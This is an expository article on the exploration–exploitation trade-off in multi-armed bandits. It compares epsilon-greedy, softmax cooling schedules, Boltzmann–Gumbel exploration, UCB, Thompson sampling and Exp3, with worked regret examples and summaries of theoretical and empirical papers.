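The standard textbook on reinforcement learning compares a greedy learner with two epsilon-greedy learners on the ten-armed testbed, a simulation of 2,000 randomly generated problems with ten arms each. The true means come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each reward is the arm's true mean plus noise with standard deviation 1. Each learner plays every problem for 1,000 rounds.

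The greedy learner improved slightly faster at first but levelled off at a reward of about 1 per round, when the best possible was about 1.55. It found the best arm in only about a third of the problems. In the others, according to the textbook, its first samples of the best arm were disappointing and it never went back. A greedy learner can also get stuck on the first arm it tries, because every estimate starts at zero. If that arm's average stays positive, the learner never tries the other nine.

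The learner with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ usually found the best arm sooner than the one with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but it never chose that arm in more than 91% of rounds, because $1 - 0.1 + 0.1/10 = 0.91$. The learner with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ improved more slowly, but its limit is 99.1%, so it would have done better in a longer run. A random pull earns 0 on average in this testbed, so the two learners approach rewards of about 1.40 and 1.53 per round. Over 1,000 rounds, epsilon-greedy earned most at an intermediate value of $\varepsilon$ and did reasonably well across a roughly tenfold range.

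How much exploration helps depends on the noise. If the rewards had a variance of 10 instead of 1, a learner would need more trials to identify the best arm, and according to the textbook, epsilon-greedy's advantage over greedy choice should be larger. Without noise, one trial would reveal an arm's true mean, so a greedy learner would have nothing left to learn after trying every arm once. The simulation covers one family of problems, with equal noise on every arm and means drawn from a single bell curve. Its results for particular values of $\varepsilon$ do not carry over to other problems, but the reason a small $\varepsilon$ does better late and a large one does better early still applies.

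### Optimistic initial values

A learner can also explore without random choices if its initial estimates are much too high. In the testbed, the textbook sets every initial estimate to 5, far above almost any true mean. Whichever arm a greedy learner tries first, the reward is nearly always lower than 5, so that arm's estimate falls and the learner switches to an arm that still looks better. It tries all ten arms several times before the estimates settle. This learner did worse than epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ at first because it explored more, and better later because it had stopped exploring.

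The effect fades as real rewards replace the initial value. If the learner uses plain averages and treats the initial value only as a placeholder, an arm's first reward replaces it completely, so optimism ensures only one trial of each arm. The testbed learner instead moved its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward, so the initial value has a weight of $0.9^n$ after $n$ pulls, which is 35% after ten pulls and about 1% after 44.

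Because the exploration ends, the reward lost to it does not grow with the horizon, but the learner can lock in again. *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* notes that with noisy rewards a good arm may get a low value by chance and never recover. Suppose a greedy learner in the running example starts as if each arm had already given five rewards in five trials. If A's first six real pulls all fail, which happens about 0.4% of the time, its estimate falls to 5/11, or 0.45. B's estimate may never fall that low, so the learner may never return to A. Starting with more imaginary successes makes this rarer but, like extra data at the start, cannot rule it out. It also makes the learner spend longer on B before settling on A.

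Optimism also doesn't help if the best arm changes after the initial values have lost their influence. A fixed $\varepsilon$ still brings the learner back to the neglected arm, but old data can make the return very slow. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, prove this with a noise-free example in which one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and another gives 0 for the first half of the run and 1 for the second half. Epsilon-greedy pulls the second arm only at random until its average passes 0.5, which requires collecting more ones than zeros from that arm. With two arms, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a change after 1,000 rounds, it has collected about 50 zeros by the time of the change and needs about another 1,000 rounds to outweigh them.

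A larger $\varepsilon$ collects the ones faster after the change, but it also collects more zeros before it, so the delay stays about as long as the period before the change. Mendelson and Tadmor show that for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, some problem with a single change of this kind leads to a regret of at least $T/8$. The delay comes from averaging over the whole history. If the learner instead moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward, seven ones lift the second arm's estimate above 0.5, which takes about 140 rounds at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. But the estimates then never settle, because the latest few rewards always carry much of the weight.

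## Can a temperature that falls over time prevent lock-in at a lower cost?

A learner with a fixed $\varepsilon$ or temperature explores as much in round one million as it did in round ten. To avoid this, it can explore less as its estimates improve, either by lowering $\varepsilon$ or by following a *cooling schedule*, which lowers the temperature over time and so raises the inverse temperature $\beta$. But if exploration fades too quickly, the learner can get stuck on a worse option, as a greedy learner can.

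### How slowly exploration has to fade

In every round, the learner has some probability of pulling A, given everything that has happened so far. With probability 1, the learner pulls A infinitely often if these probabilities sum to infinity over an endless run, and only finitely often if the sum is finite. This is an extended version of the Borel–Cantelli lemma. The textbook version assumes independent events when the sum is infinite, but the extended version also covers a bandit learner, whose pulls are dependent because each one changes the estimates and therefore the later probabilities.

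Suppose the learner pulls A with probability $1/t$ in round $t$. The chance that it does not pull A between round 101 and round $N$ is $100/N$, which falls to zero as $N$ grows, so the learner always eventually pulls A again. If it instead pulls A with probability $1/t^2$, the chance that it never pulls A again after round 100 is 100/101, or about 99%. The probability of pulling A falls to zero in both cases, but only the second learner can lock in permanently.

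We cannot tell from the test how long the return takes. At a rate of $1/t$, there is a 10% chance that the learner has not pulled A by round 1,000 and a 1% chance that it has not by round 10,000. The learner always returns to A eventually, but the average wait is infinite.

### A falling epsilon

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, used the summability test to find rules that try every option infinitely often and still become greedy in the limit. One such rule is epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon_t = c/t$, where $c$ is between 0 and 1. The probability of choosing each arm in round $t$ is then at least $c/(Kt)$, and these probabilities add up to infinity over all rounds.

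This rules out permanent lock-in, but lock-in can still last a long time. With two arms and $c = 0.5$, a learner that has turned away from A tries it only three or four times in a million rounds on average. If it last tried A in round 1,000, there is a 32% chance that it will not try it again by round 100,000.

Logarithmic regret requires many more trials, and the number depends on the gap. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed the schedule

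$$\varepsilon_t = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{cK}{d^2 t}\right\},$$

where $d$ is a number no larger than the smallest gap. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $c$ is greater than 5, the probability of pulling any given worse arm in round $t$ is at most about $c/(d^2t)$. Summed over the rounds, this gives logarithmic regret.

The proof splits the pulls of a worse arm into random ones and mistaken greedy ones. By round $t$, the learner has tried every arm at random about $(c/d^2)\ln t$ times, up to an additive constant. The chance that the learner still ranks the arms wrongly after that many trials falls as a power of $t$, with an exponent that grows with $c$. Once $c$ is large enough, that chance falls faster than $1/t$, and nearly all the remaining regret comes from the random pulls.

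In the running example, with $d = 0.1$ and $c$ just above 5, the learner chooses at random for 1,000 rounds and then with probability $1000/t$ in round $t$. Over a million rounds, the random pulls add about 395 to the regret. This is nearly six times the 68 given by the Lai–Robbins rate, but far less than the 5,000 added by a fixed $\varepsilon$ of 0.1.

However, the learner must choose $d$ without knowing the gap. A cautious choice of $d = 0.01$ makes it explore about 42 times as much and lose about 16,500 over the same million rounds. If it uses $d = 0.1$ when the gap is really 0.01, the theorem no longer applies. A rough calculation suggests that the chance of B looking better than A then falls like $t^{-0.1}$, so it only halves between round 1,000 and round one million.

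Auer and colleagues also ran the rule on seven problems with two or ten arms, for 100,000 rounds each. They set $d$ to the true gap and still found no value of $c$ that worked reasonably well on all seven. When they searched for the best $c$ for each problem, the rule nearly always beat their two versions of UCB. It did worse on two of the ten-armed problems, where it used too many pulls on the nine inferior arms. With a badly chosen $c$, its performance usually deteriorated quickly. The good results therefore depended on knowing the gap in advance and tuning $c$ on the same problem used for the test.

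### How fast softmax has to cool

A softmax learner also has to keep exploring, but its probabilities depend on the estimates, which makes the schedule harder to choose. Take schedules of the form $\beta_t = b \ln t$, so that the temperature in round $t$ is $1/(b\ln t)$. An arm whose estimate is lower than the other arm's by some amount $g$ then has a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_t g}} = \frac{1}{1+t^{\,bg}}.$$

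Suppose first that the learner already knows the true means, so $g$ is the gap $\Delta$ and the learner pulls B with probability of about $t^{-b\Delta}$. If $b\Delta$ is less than 1, these probabilities sum to order $T^{1-b\Delta}$, so regret grows as a power of $T$. For logarithmic regret, $b$ must be at least $1/\Delta$. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove this in a slightly more general form and describe $\ln t/\Delta$ as the slowest rate at which $\beta_t$ can grow while keeping regret logarithmic. With a gap of 0.1, that rate is $10\ln t$.

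They then prove that fast cooling is dangerous. On some problem with two arms and rewards between 0 and 1, a schedule with $b$ greater than 2 has linear regret. In their example, B always pays exactly 0.5 and A pays 1 with a probability somewhat above 0.5. With A's usual probability of 0.6 and $b = 3$, the argument runs as follows:

1. The learner tries each arm once, and A pays 0. This happens in 40% of runs.
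2. A's estimate is now 0 and B's is exactly 0.5. B's estimate never changes, because B always pays the same, and A's changes only if the learner tries A again.
3. The learner therefore tries A in round $t$ with a probability of $1/(1+t^{1.5})$.
4. These probabilities have a finite sum, so there is a positive chance that the learner never tries A again. Multiplying the chances of not trying it in round 3, round 4 and so on gives about 29%.
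5. At least 12% of all runs therefore stay on B for ever, and regret grows by at least 0.012 per round.

The published proof is cruder because it has to cover every such schedule. It considers the case where A has returned only zeros up to some late round $t_0$, after which the chance of ever trying A again is at most one half. The probability of so many zeros can be tiny, but it does not depend on $T$, so the regret is still linear.

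The two requirements conflict when $1/\Delta$ is greater than 2, that is, when the gap is below 1/2. The table shows this for the same two arms. The second column assumes that the estimates have become accurate, and the third assumes that A's first reward was 0.

| $b$ in $\beta_t = b\ln t$ | B's share of pulls around round one million | Chance that the learner never tries A again |
|---|---|---|
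| 1 | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | 6% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 29% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 99% |

At $b = 10$, the rate needed for logarithmic regret, the learner is in practice greedy from the third round.

The limit of 2 comes from B's reward of 0.5 and is not safe for other problems. If B always pays 0.9 and A pays 1 with probability 0.95, a first reward of 0 from A puts its estimate 0.9 below B's. The learner then tries A with a probability of about $t^{-0.9b}$, and the sum of these probabilities is finite for every $b$ above 1.11. Moving B's reward closer to 1 gives such a problem for any $b$ above 1.

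Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also tested cooling in simulations with ten arms, one giving a reward with probability 0.51 and the others with probability 0.5, over a million rounds. They tried a constant temperature, one that fell like $1/\ln t$ and one that fell like $1/\sqrt{t}$, each multiplied by a constant that they varied widely. Some versions did reasonably well when the early rewards were typical and the constant suited the problem. To imitate the bad start in their proof, they then set the first 5,000 rewards of the best arm to 0. Every version of standard softmax failed to identify the best arm, while UCB and their own modification of softmax, which adds more noise to the scores of arms with few trials, still did well.

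### Exploring first and cooling afterwards

A softmax learner can avoid the conflict if it cools only after it has good estimates. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give a schedule for rewards between 0 and 1:

$$\beta_t = 1 \;\text{ for } t < t_1, \qquad \beta_t = \frac{\ln(t\Delta^2)}{\Delta} \;\text{ for } t \geq t_1, \qquad t_1 = \frac{16\,e\,K \ln T}{\Delta^2}.$$

Their theorem bounds the regret by $t_1 + 9K/\Delta^2$, which is logarithmic in $T$. During the first phase, the temperature is so high compared with the rewards that every arm gets at least $1/(eK)$ of the pulls. The learner then lowers the temperature at about the rate that keeps late regret low.

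The gap determines how long the schedule explores and how fast it cools afterwards. If the learner assumes too large a gap, it stops exploring before it can tell the arms apart, then cools quickly around what may be the wrong arm. If it assumes a gap ten times too small, the first phase is a hundred times as long. The schedule also needs the horizon, because a first phase of fixed length would leave a fixed chance of a wrong ranking, and the loss from that mistake grows in proportion to $T$. Lengthening the phase with $\ln T$ makes that chance small enough to keep the expected loss from a wrong ranking bounded.

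The first phase is also long, lasting about 120,000 of a million rounds in the running example. The learner pulls B in 47.5% of those rounds and loses about 5,700, slightly more than with a fixed $\varepsilon$ of 0.1. The schedule is much better only over longer horizons. Over a billion rounds, the learner loses about 8,600 in the first phase, compared with five million with a fixed $\varepsilon$ of 0.1.

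### What the 2017 result rules out

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues write in their abstract that softmax behaves suboptimally with any monotone schedule, meaning one in which $\beta$ never falls. Later papers describe this result more strongly. For example, *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes it as showing that any monotone schedule can have linear regret when there are few arms.

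The theorems prove less than that. If a schedule stays below $\ln t/\Delta$ by a constant factor, regret grows as a power of $T$, which is faster than logarithmic but slower than linear. If it grows like $b \ln t$ with $b$ greater than 2, regret is linear on at least one problem. Even the abstract's wording is too broad, because the successful schedule above is monotone, although the paper calls it non-monotone. In the running example, $\beta$ jumps from 1 to about 71 at the end of the first phase and keeps rising.

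That schedule works because its length and speed depend on $T$ and $\Delta$. A learner that does not know them could postpone the cooling by a fixed number of rounds, but this would not be enough, because A may give a reward of 0 in every trial during the delay. The argument about B then applies.

The schedule $\beta_t = \ln t$ is monotone and prevents permanent lock-in on any problem with rewards between 0 and 1. In round $t$, softmax then selects each arm with probability at least $1/(1+(K-1)t)$, and these lower bounds add up to infinity. The estimates therefore eventually become accurate, as they do with a fixed temperature. But B's share of the pulls now shrinks to zero, so regret is sublinear on every such problem.

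This schedule shifts choices away from B very slowly. With a gap of 0.1, B's share is $1/(1+t^{0.1})$ once the estimates are accurate. It is 33% in round 1,000, 20% in round one million and 11% in round one billion, and it does not reach 1% until about round $10^{20}$. Over a million rounds, regret is about 22,000, not much better than the 27,000 at a fixed temperature of 0.1. A gap of 0.1 is close to the worst case for this schedule over a million rounds, because softmax loses most when the gap is about 1.28 times the temperature, and the temperature in round one million is 0.072.

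Singh and colleagues proposed a schedule that adapts to the data. In a bandit problem, it sets

$$\beta_t = \frac{\ln t}{C_t},$$

where $C_t$ is the difference between the highest and the lowest current estimate. The arm with the lowest estimate then always has a weight of $1/t$ relative to the leader's, however far behind it is, so no arm's probability falls below $1/(Kt)$. When the estimates settle at 0.6 and 0.5, $C_t$ is 0.1 and the schedule becomes $10 \ln t$, the rate needed for low late costs. No one has to know the gap in advance, because the learner estimates it along the way.

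With two arms, however, this learner pulls the arm with the lower estimate with probability exactly $1/(1+t)$, so it is the same as epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon_t = 2/(1+t)$. If A falls behind at the start and stays behind, the learner tries it only about 13 more times in a million rounds, compared with about 3,950 random trials under Auer and colleagues' schedule. Thirteen trials may be enough to correct an estimate after a single bad reward, but they often cannot show which of two similar arms is better. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that the adaptive schedule has sublinear regret, but that one can easily construct problems where the regret grows at least like $T^{1-\alpha}$, for arbitrarily small $\alpha$.

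The same trade-off appears in problems where a choice also changes the situation that the learner faces next. A standard method for such problems is Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, combined it with a softmax rule whose $\beta$ grows like $b \ln t$. They proved that if $b$ is small enough, the estimates converge to the true values and regret is bounded by two terms, one of which grows like $T^{1-b\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in long-run value. Their condition on $b$ keeps this exponent at 15/16 or above, and it approaches 1 as the gap shrinks. They obtained a bound close to $T^{9/10}$, whatever the gap, by mixing softmax with a slowly decaying share of uniformly random choices. These are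 upper bounds, so the actual regret may be lower.

### Many arms, many of them good

The failures above all involve an arm that is clearly better than the rest. Overman and Bayati studied problems with many arms, several of which are nearly as good as the best. They proved that in such problems the softmax temperature can fall very fast without much loss.

In their model, there are $m$ arms with rewards of 0 or 1, and each arm's mean is an independent draw from the same distribution. The condition concerns how many means lie close to 1. For small $x$, the probability that a mean is at least $1-x$ must be roughly proportional to $x$:

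$$c_0\,x \;\leq\; \Pr(\text{mean} \geq 1-x) \;\leq\; C_0\,x,$$

with positive constants $c_0$ and $C_0$. The uniform distribution between 0 and 1 satisfies this. With 200 uniformly distributed arms, about ten have a mean above 0.95.

The learner tries every arm once and then follows softmax with any schedule in which $\beta$ never falls. Its regret, averaged over the draws of the means, is at most a constant times

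$$m + T\delta + m\bigl(1+\ln(1/\delta)\bigr) + \frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\beta_t\delta} + T e^{-cm\delta}.$$

Here $\delta$ is a small number the analyst chooses to set how far below perfect an arm can be and still count as good. The first term includes the reward lost by trying every arm once. The second is the loss from settling for an arm that is merely good, and the third is the loss from discarding the poor ones. The sum covers the softmax choices of arms with clearly lower estimates, and the last term covers the unlikely case that too few arms are good.

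Overman and Bayati set $\delta$ proportional to $\ln T/m$ and let $\beta_t$ grow like $(b/\delta)\ln t$ with $b > 1$. The sum then stays bounded, and the total is of order $m + T/m$, apart from logarithmic factors. This total is smallest when there are about $\sqrt{T}$ arms, and regret then grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$. That rate is close to the best possible in this setting, and earlier work had proved it for a greedy learner.

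As with a greedy learner, so many arms are good that losing any one of them reduces the total reward only slightly. When softmax picks an arm other than the current leader, it mostly picks another with a high estimate, which is usually good as well. Cooling this fast does not prevent lock-in. With 224 arms and 50,000 rounds, the inverse temperature in the simulations is about $41 \ln t$, so an arm whose first reward is 0 has almost no chance of a second trial, even if it is the best one.

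The simulations used uniformly distributed means. With 50,000 rounds and 20 arms, average regret was 1,056 for the greedy learner and 604 for cooled softmax, so some randomness helped. Thompson sampling, which takes account of how uncertain each estimate is, had a regret of 102. The differences disappeared as the number of arms grew. Greedy choice and cooled softmax did equally well from about 50 arms onwards, and with 5,000 rounds and 400 arms, softmax had a regret of 398 and Thompson sampling 444.

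With very many arms, most of the regret came from having to try each arm once. Overman and Bayati therefore also tested learners that skip this first trial and start from a prior estimate for each arm. With 2,000 arms and 50,000 rounds, the softmax version had a regret of 77 with accurate prior estimates and 174 with very noisy ones, compared with roughly 2,000 without a prior. The noisy estimates did more harm with 20 arms, where the softmax version had a regret of 588, compared with 123 for Thompson sampling with the same prior.

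The guarantee is an average over problems drawn from the assumed distribution, and the method does worse when good arms are rare. In an experiment with 5,000 rounds, Overman and Bayati varied the share of arms with means close to 1. From the most to the least favourable distribution, the greedy learner's regret rose from 43 to 389 with 50 arms and from 266 to 613 with 400 arms. They suggest that a language model that often produces correct answers during reinforcement learning resembles a bandit with many good arms, but their theorem does not cover that case.

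## Do methods that track uncertainty avoid lock-in better than a temperature does?

A softmax learner ignores how often it has tried each arm, so a single zero lowers an arm's chance of being chosen as much as a thousand zeros do. Methods that take the number of tries into account return to the best arm far sooner after a bad start than a low-temperature softmax learner does. But a well-tuned softmax learner often loses less reward in short simulations, and some of the best alternatives still neglect the best arm for a very long time in rare runs.

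### Softmax as noisy greedy choice

Softmax is equivalent to a greedy rule with added noise. Suppose the learner adds noise $\tau Z_a$ to each arm's score $s_a$ in each round and pulls the arm with the highest total. If the $Z_a$ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a draw below $z$ is $\exp(-e^{-z})$, the learner pulls each arm with the same probability as softmax.

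To see why, write $W = \sum_b e^{s_b/\tau}$. The probability density for arm $a$ having a total of $x$ while every other total is lower is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\, e^{s_a/\tau}\, e^{-x/\tau} \exp\bigl(-W e^{-x/\tau}\bigr),$$

because the Gumbel probabilities of all the arms multiply into a single exponential. Integrating over $x$ gives $e^{s_a/\tau}/W$, which is the softmax formula.

The temperature is therefore the size of the noise, and softmax adds equally large noise to every arm. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues change this in a rule they call *Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration*. The learner pulls the arm with the highest value of

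$$\hat\mu_a + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_a}}\, Z_a,$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's empirical mean, $n_a$ is its number of pulls and $C$ is a constant. The noise shrinks as fast as the typical error of the empirical mean. If both arms have had $n$ pulls, the rule is ordinary softmax with a temperature of $C/\sqrt{n}$. Each arm in effect cools at its own pace, and an arm that the learner neglects stays warm.

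Suppose that A gave no reward on its only trial and B has an empirical mean of 0.5 after 100 pulls. With $C = 0.5$, the noise has a scale of 0.5 for A and 0.05 for B. If the draws are 1.4 for A and 0.3 for B, the totals are 0.7 and 0.515, so the learner pulls A. Over all possible draws, it pulls A 44% of the time, while softmax with $\tau = 0.05$ would do so about once in 22,000 rounds. (The published rule shifts every draw up by 0.577. In softmax that would make no difference, but here it slightly favours arms with few pulls, and the 44% includes it.)

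If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $C = 0.5$ is the recommended value, and nobody has to know the gap or the horizon. In general, the authors recommend setting $C$ to $\sigma$, a number such that the rewards stray from their mean no more than normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$ would. Regret is then at most of the order of

$$\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0} \frac{\sigma^2 \ln^2(T\Delta_a^2/\sigma^2)}{\Delta_a}.$$

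The logarithm is squared because of the shape of the noise. Once the estimates are accurate, the learner pulls B with a probability roughly proportional to $e^{-\Delta\sqrt{n}/C}$, where $n$ is B's number of pulls. This probability falls below $1/T$ only when $n$ reaches about $C^2 \ln^2 T/\Delta^2$. For the running example, a rough calculation gives a regret of about 180 over a million rounds, compared with 68 at the Lai–Robbins rate and 5,000 for an epsilon-greedy learner with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

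A second bound, $200\,\sigma\sqrt{KT}\ln K$, holds whatever the gaps are. With two arms and a million rounds it is about 98,000, almost as much as the learner would lose by always pulling B, so only its rate of growth is informative. That rate is close to the best possible, though this method provably cannot avoid the factor $\ln K$.

Like softmax, the rule still needs a reward scale. If $C$ is smaller than $\sigma$, part of the bound grows by a factor of $e^{\sigma^2/2C^2}$, which is about 7 when $C$ is half of $\sigma$ and about 270,000 when $C$ is a fifth of $\sigma$. Even so, the regret grows only like $\ln^2 T$.

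### UCB and Thompson sampling

The UCB family of algorithms ("upper confidence bound") adds a bonus instead of noise. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, credits the simplest version to a 1995 paper by Agrawal. In round $t$, the learner pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}.$$

Suppose B always gives 0.5 and A gave 0 on its only trial. In round 4, A's value is 1.665 and B's is 1.677, so the learner pulls B. In round 5, A's value has risen to 1.79 and B's has fallen to 1.54, so the learner pulls A. Under this rule, the learner always returns to an underrated arm because the arm's bonus keeps growing while $n_a$ stays the same, unlike the fixed-width confidence bands described earlier.

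This rule's regret is provably at most $8\ln T/\Delta$ for each worse arm plus a small constant, or about 1,100 over a million rounds in the running example. Unlike epsilon-greedy with a falling $\varepsilon$, UCB achieves logarithmic regret without knowing the gap.

Thompson sampling, introduced in Thompson's 1933 paper, keeps a probability distribution for each arm's mean reward. The learner draws one value at random from each distribution, pulls the arm with the highest draw and updates that arm's distribution. For rewards of 0 or 1, these are usually Beta distributions, as in *Massively Parallel Reinforcement Learning with a Chaotic Reconfigurable Clockless Chip* (2026), which uses Thompson sampling and a UCB variant as baselines for new hardware.

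If the learner starts by treating every mean between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after $k$ zeros in $k$ trials the chance that A's draw exceeds 0.5 is $(1/2)^{k+1}$, or 25% after one zero and about 1 in 2,000 after ten. This chance shrinks as evidence against A accumulates.

The table shows how long it takes for A to be pulled again if every pull of A so far has returned zero and B's mean is 0.5 after very many pulls. If A's true mean is 0.6, its first ten pulls all return zero in about one in 9,500 runs.

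| Rule | Average wait after one zero | Average wait after ten zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, $\tau = 0.05$ | 22,000 rounds | 22,000 rounds |
| Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 20 rounds | 20 rounds |
| Boltzmann–Gumbel, $C = 0.5$ | 2 rounds | 14 rounds |
| Thompson sampling | 4 rounds | 2,048 rounds |
| UCB | 1 round | 1 round |

### Exp3

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, took a different approach with an algorithm called Exp3. It is a bandit version of Hedge, and it keeps softmax and the shared temperature but changes the scores. The learner pulls arm $a$ with probability

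$$p_a = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{G_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{G_b/\tau}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}, \qquad \tau = \frac{K}{\varepsilon},$$

where $G_a$ is an estimate of the total reward that arm $a$ would have given if the learner had pulled it in every round. After a pull of arm $a$ with reward $x$, the learner adds $x/p_a$ to $G_a$ and leaves the other totals alone.

With two arms and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the temperature is 20. If A's probability has fallen to its minimum of 0.05 and A then gives a reward of 1, the learner divides the reward by 0.05 and adds 20 to A's total, which multiplies A's weight by $e$. A reward of 1 from B, at a probability of 0.95, adds only 1.05. Dividing by the probability exactly offsets how rarely the learner pulls A, so on average A's total grows by 0.6 per round and B's by 0.5. A therefore makes up a deficit of 100 in about 1,000 rounds.

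Dividing the totals by the number of rounds gives estimated means and changes the temperature to $20/t$. With ordinary empirical means, such fast cooling would cause permanent lock-in. In Exp3, the corrected totals and the minimum probability of $\varepsilon/K$ prevent it. Auer and his co-authors include the random share because a good arm with poor early rewards might otherwise not get another chance.

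A fixed $\varepsilon$ again causes linear regret, so the learner has to choose it based on the horizon. With the best setting, about 0.0009 for two arms and a million rounds, regret relative to the best single arm is at most $2.63\sqrt{KT\ln K}$, or about 3,100. This guarantee is weaker than UCB's in the running example, but it holds for any sequence of rewards fixed in advance, even if the arms' means change over time.

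### What experiments found

The theoretical advantages of tracking uncertainty often do not show up in simulations. *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms and Empirical Evaluation* (Vermorel and Mohri, 2005) compared epsilon-greedy, softmax, Exp3 and several other rules on artificial problems with normally distributed rewards and on data from a real computer network. The paper also introduced Poker, which adds to each arm's estimate the expected value of learning more about it over the remaining rounds. Poker did well in several experiments, but plain epsilon-greedy was often hard to beat.

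Kuleshov and Precup criticised that study for leaving out UCB, not tuning every method as well as possible and not varying the noise. They tested twelve settings, combining 2, 5, 10 or 50 arms with normally distributed rewards that had a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.1 or 1. They drew the true means uniformly between 0 and 1 and ran each setting 1,000 times for 1,000 rounds. They tuned each method separately for each setting.

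Softmax had the lowest regret in nine of the twelve settings. In the other three, with the noisiest rewards and 2, 5 or 10 arms, it came second to UCB1-Tuned, a version of UCB that adjusts its bonus to each arm's observed variance. Epsilon-greedy did almost as well as softmax. The UCB methods did much worse as the number of arms grew.

The results depended heavily on tuning. The table shows total regret for softmax with ten arms at four of the temperatures they tried.

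| Temperature | Standard deviation 0.01 | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 112.6 |
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 8.2 | 101.9 |
| 0.05 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 87.9 |
| 0.1 | 54.1 | 53.5 | 95.4 |

The temperature that works best for the noisiest rewards gives nearly five times the lowest regret when there is almost no noise. A learner that did not know the noise level in advance could not have chosen the right temperature. UCB has no temperature to tune, and its bonus is sized for much more noise than the easier settings had.

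The low-noise settings are also a weak test of lock-in. With ten means drawn uniformly, trying every arm once gives an average regret of 4.1. The best softmax learner had a regret of 4.2, so it explored hardly more than that. When the noise is 0.01, one trial is enough to rank most arms, so an early mistake is unlikely. Kuleshov and Precup also started every estimate at 1, which makes a learner try each arm early on at any temperature. UCB1-Tuned mostly won in their noisiest settings, where early mistakes are common. The runs lasted 1,000 rounds, which also limits how much regret a learner can build up by getting stuck.

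The same paper simulated a real trial of two treatments for opioid addiction. The better treatment worked for 77% of in-patients and the other for 22%. On average, UCB1-Tuned successfully treated 241 of the 360 simulated patients, softmax 239, epsilon-greedy 236 and standard UCB 228. With such a large difference between treatments, every method finds the better one quickly.

Neither study tested Thompson sampling. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, Chapelle and Li found it highly competitive on simulated and real data and argued that it should be a standard baseline. According to *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025), Thompson sampling often performs better than UCB in practice, although its theoretical guarantees are generally slightly weaker.

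*Design Experiments to Compare Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2026) compares Thompson sampling with epsilon-greedy ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) on five arms with means of 1, 0.8, −2, −3 and −4 and normally distributed noise. The example illustrates a weakness of each method, though the paper is about running such comparisons efficiently and does not rank the two. Epsilon-greedy loses about 0.24 per round indefinitely, nearly all of it on the three worst arms. Thompson sampling avoids this, but the number of times it pulls the second-best arm varies widely between runs, and the variance grows at least in proportion to the horizon.

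### Rare, very bad runs

The variation comes from the rare runs described at the beginning, in which an algorithm that exactly meets the Lai–Robbins bound neglects the best arm for a very long time. Thompson sampling is such an algorithm, and the running example shows how these runs arise. A's first $k$ pulls all fail with probability $0.4^k$, and the average wait for A's next pull is then $2^{k+1}$ rounds. Each further failure doubles the average wait and multiplies the probability by 0.4. A wait ten times as long is therefore about one-twentieth as likely, which matches Fan and Glynn's formula.

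A wait of about 1,000 rounds follows nine zeros in a row, which happen in about one run in 3,800. A wait of about a million rounds follows nineteen zeros in a row, which happen in about one run in 36 million. With softmax at $\tau = 0.02$, a far longer wait follows a single zero, which happens in 40% of runs.

In 2009, Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári had already given an upper limit on how often one version of UCB has such runs. The limit falls as a power of the regret, and the power depends on how much the algorithm explores. Fan and Glynn point out that an upper limit cannot show that bad runs are that common, but their own lower bounds do. Panda and Agrawal proved that, when rewards can take only finitely many values, the frequency of bad runs in a generalized version of UCB exactly matches the lower bound.

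Wrong assumptions about the rewards make bad runs more common. Fan and Glynn studied a version of UCB designed for normally distributed rewards with a variance of 1. If the true variance is 2, the chance that the algorithm spends most of $T$ rounds on the worse arm shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so average regret grows at least roughly like $\sqrt{T}$ instead of logarithmically. If the variance is 4, regret grows at least like $T^{0.75}$. Regret can also grow faster than logarithmically when the variance is right but an arm's successive rewards are correlated, because a bad start then tends to last longer. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive rewards, regret grows at least like $T^{2/3}$.

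More exploration makes bad runs rarer. With Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, A would need about 56 zeros in a row before its average wait reached 1,000 rounds, which has a probability of about $10^{-22}$. The same rough calculation suggests that the probability of a long wait falls faster than any power of its length. However, regret grows like $\ln^2 T$ instead of $\ln T$. In the paper on Exp3, Auer and colleagues also describe a more complex algorithm whose regret stays below a multiple of $\sqrt{KT\ln(KT/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Making $\delta$ a million times smaller adds only about 14 to the logarithm, but regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is much higher than UCB's when the gap is large.

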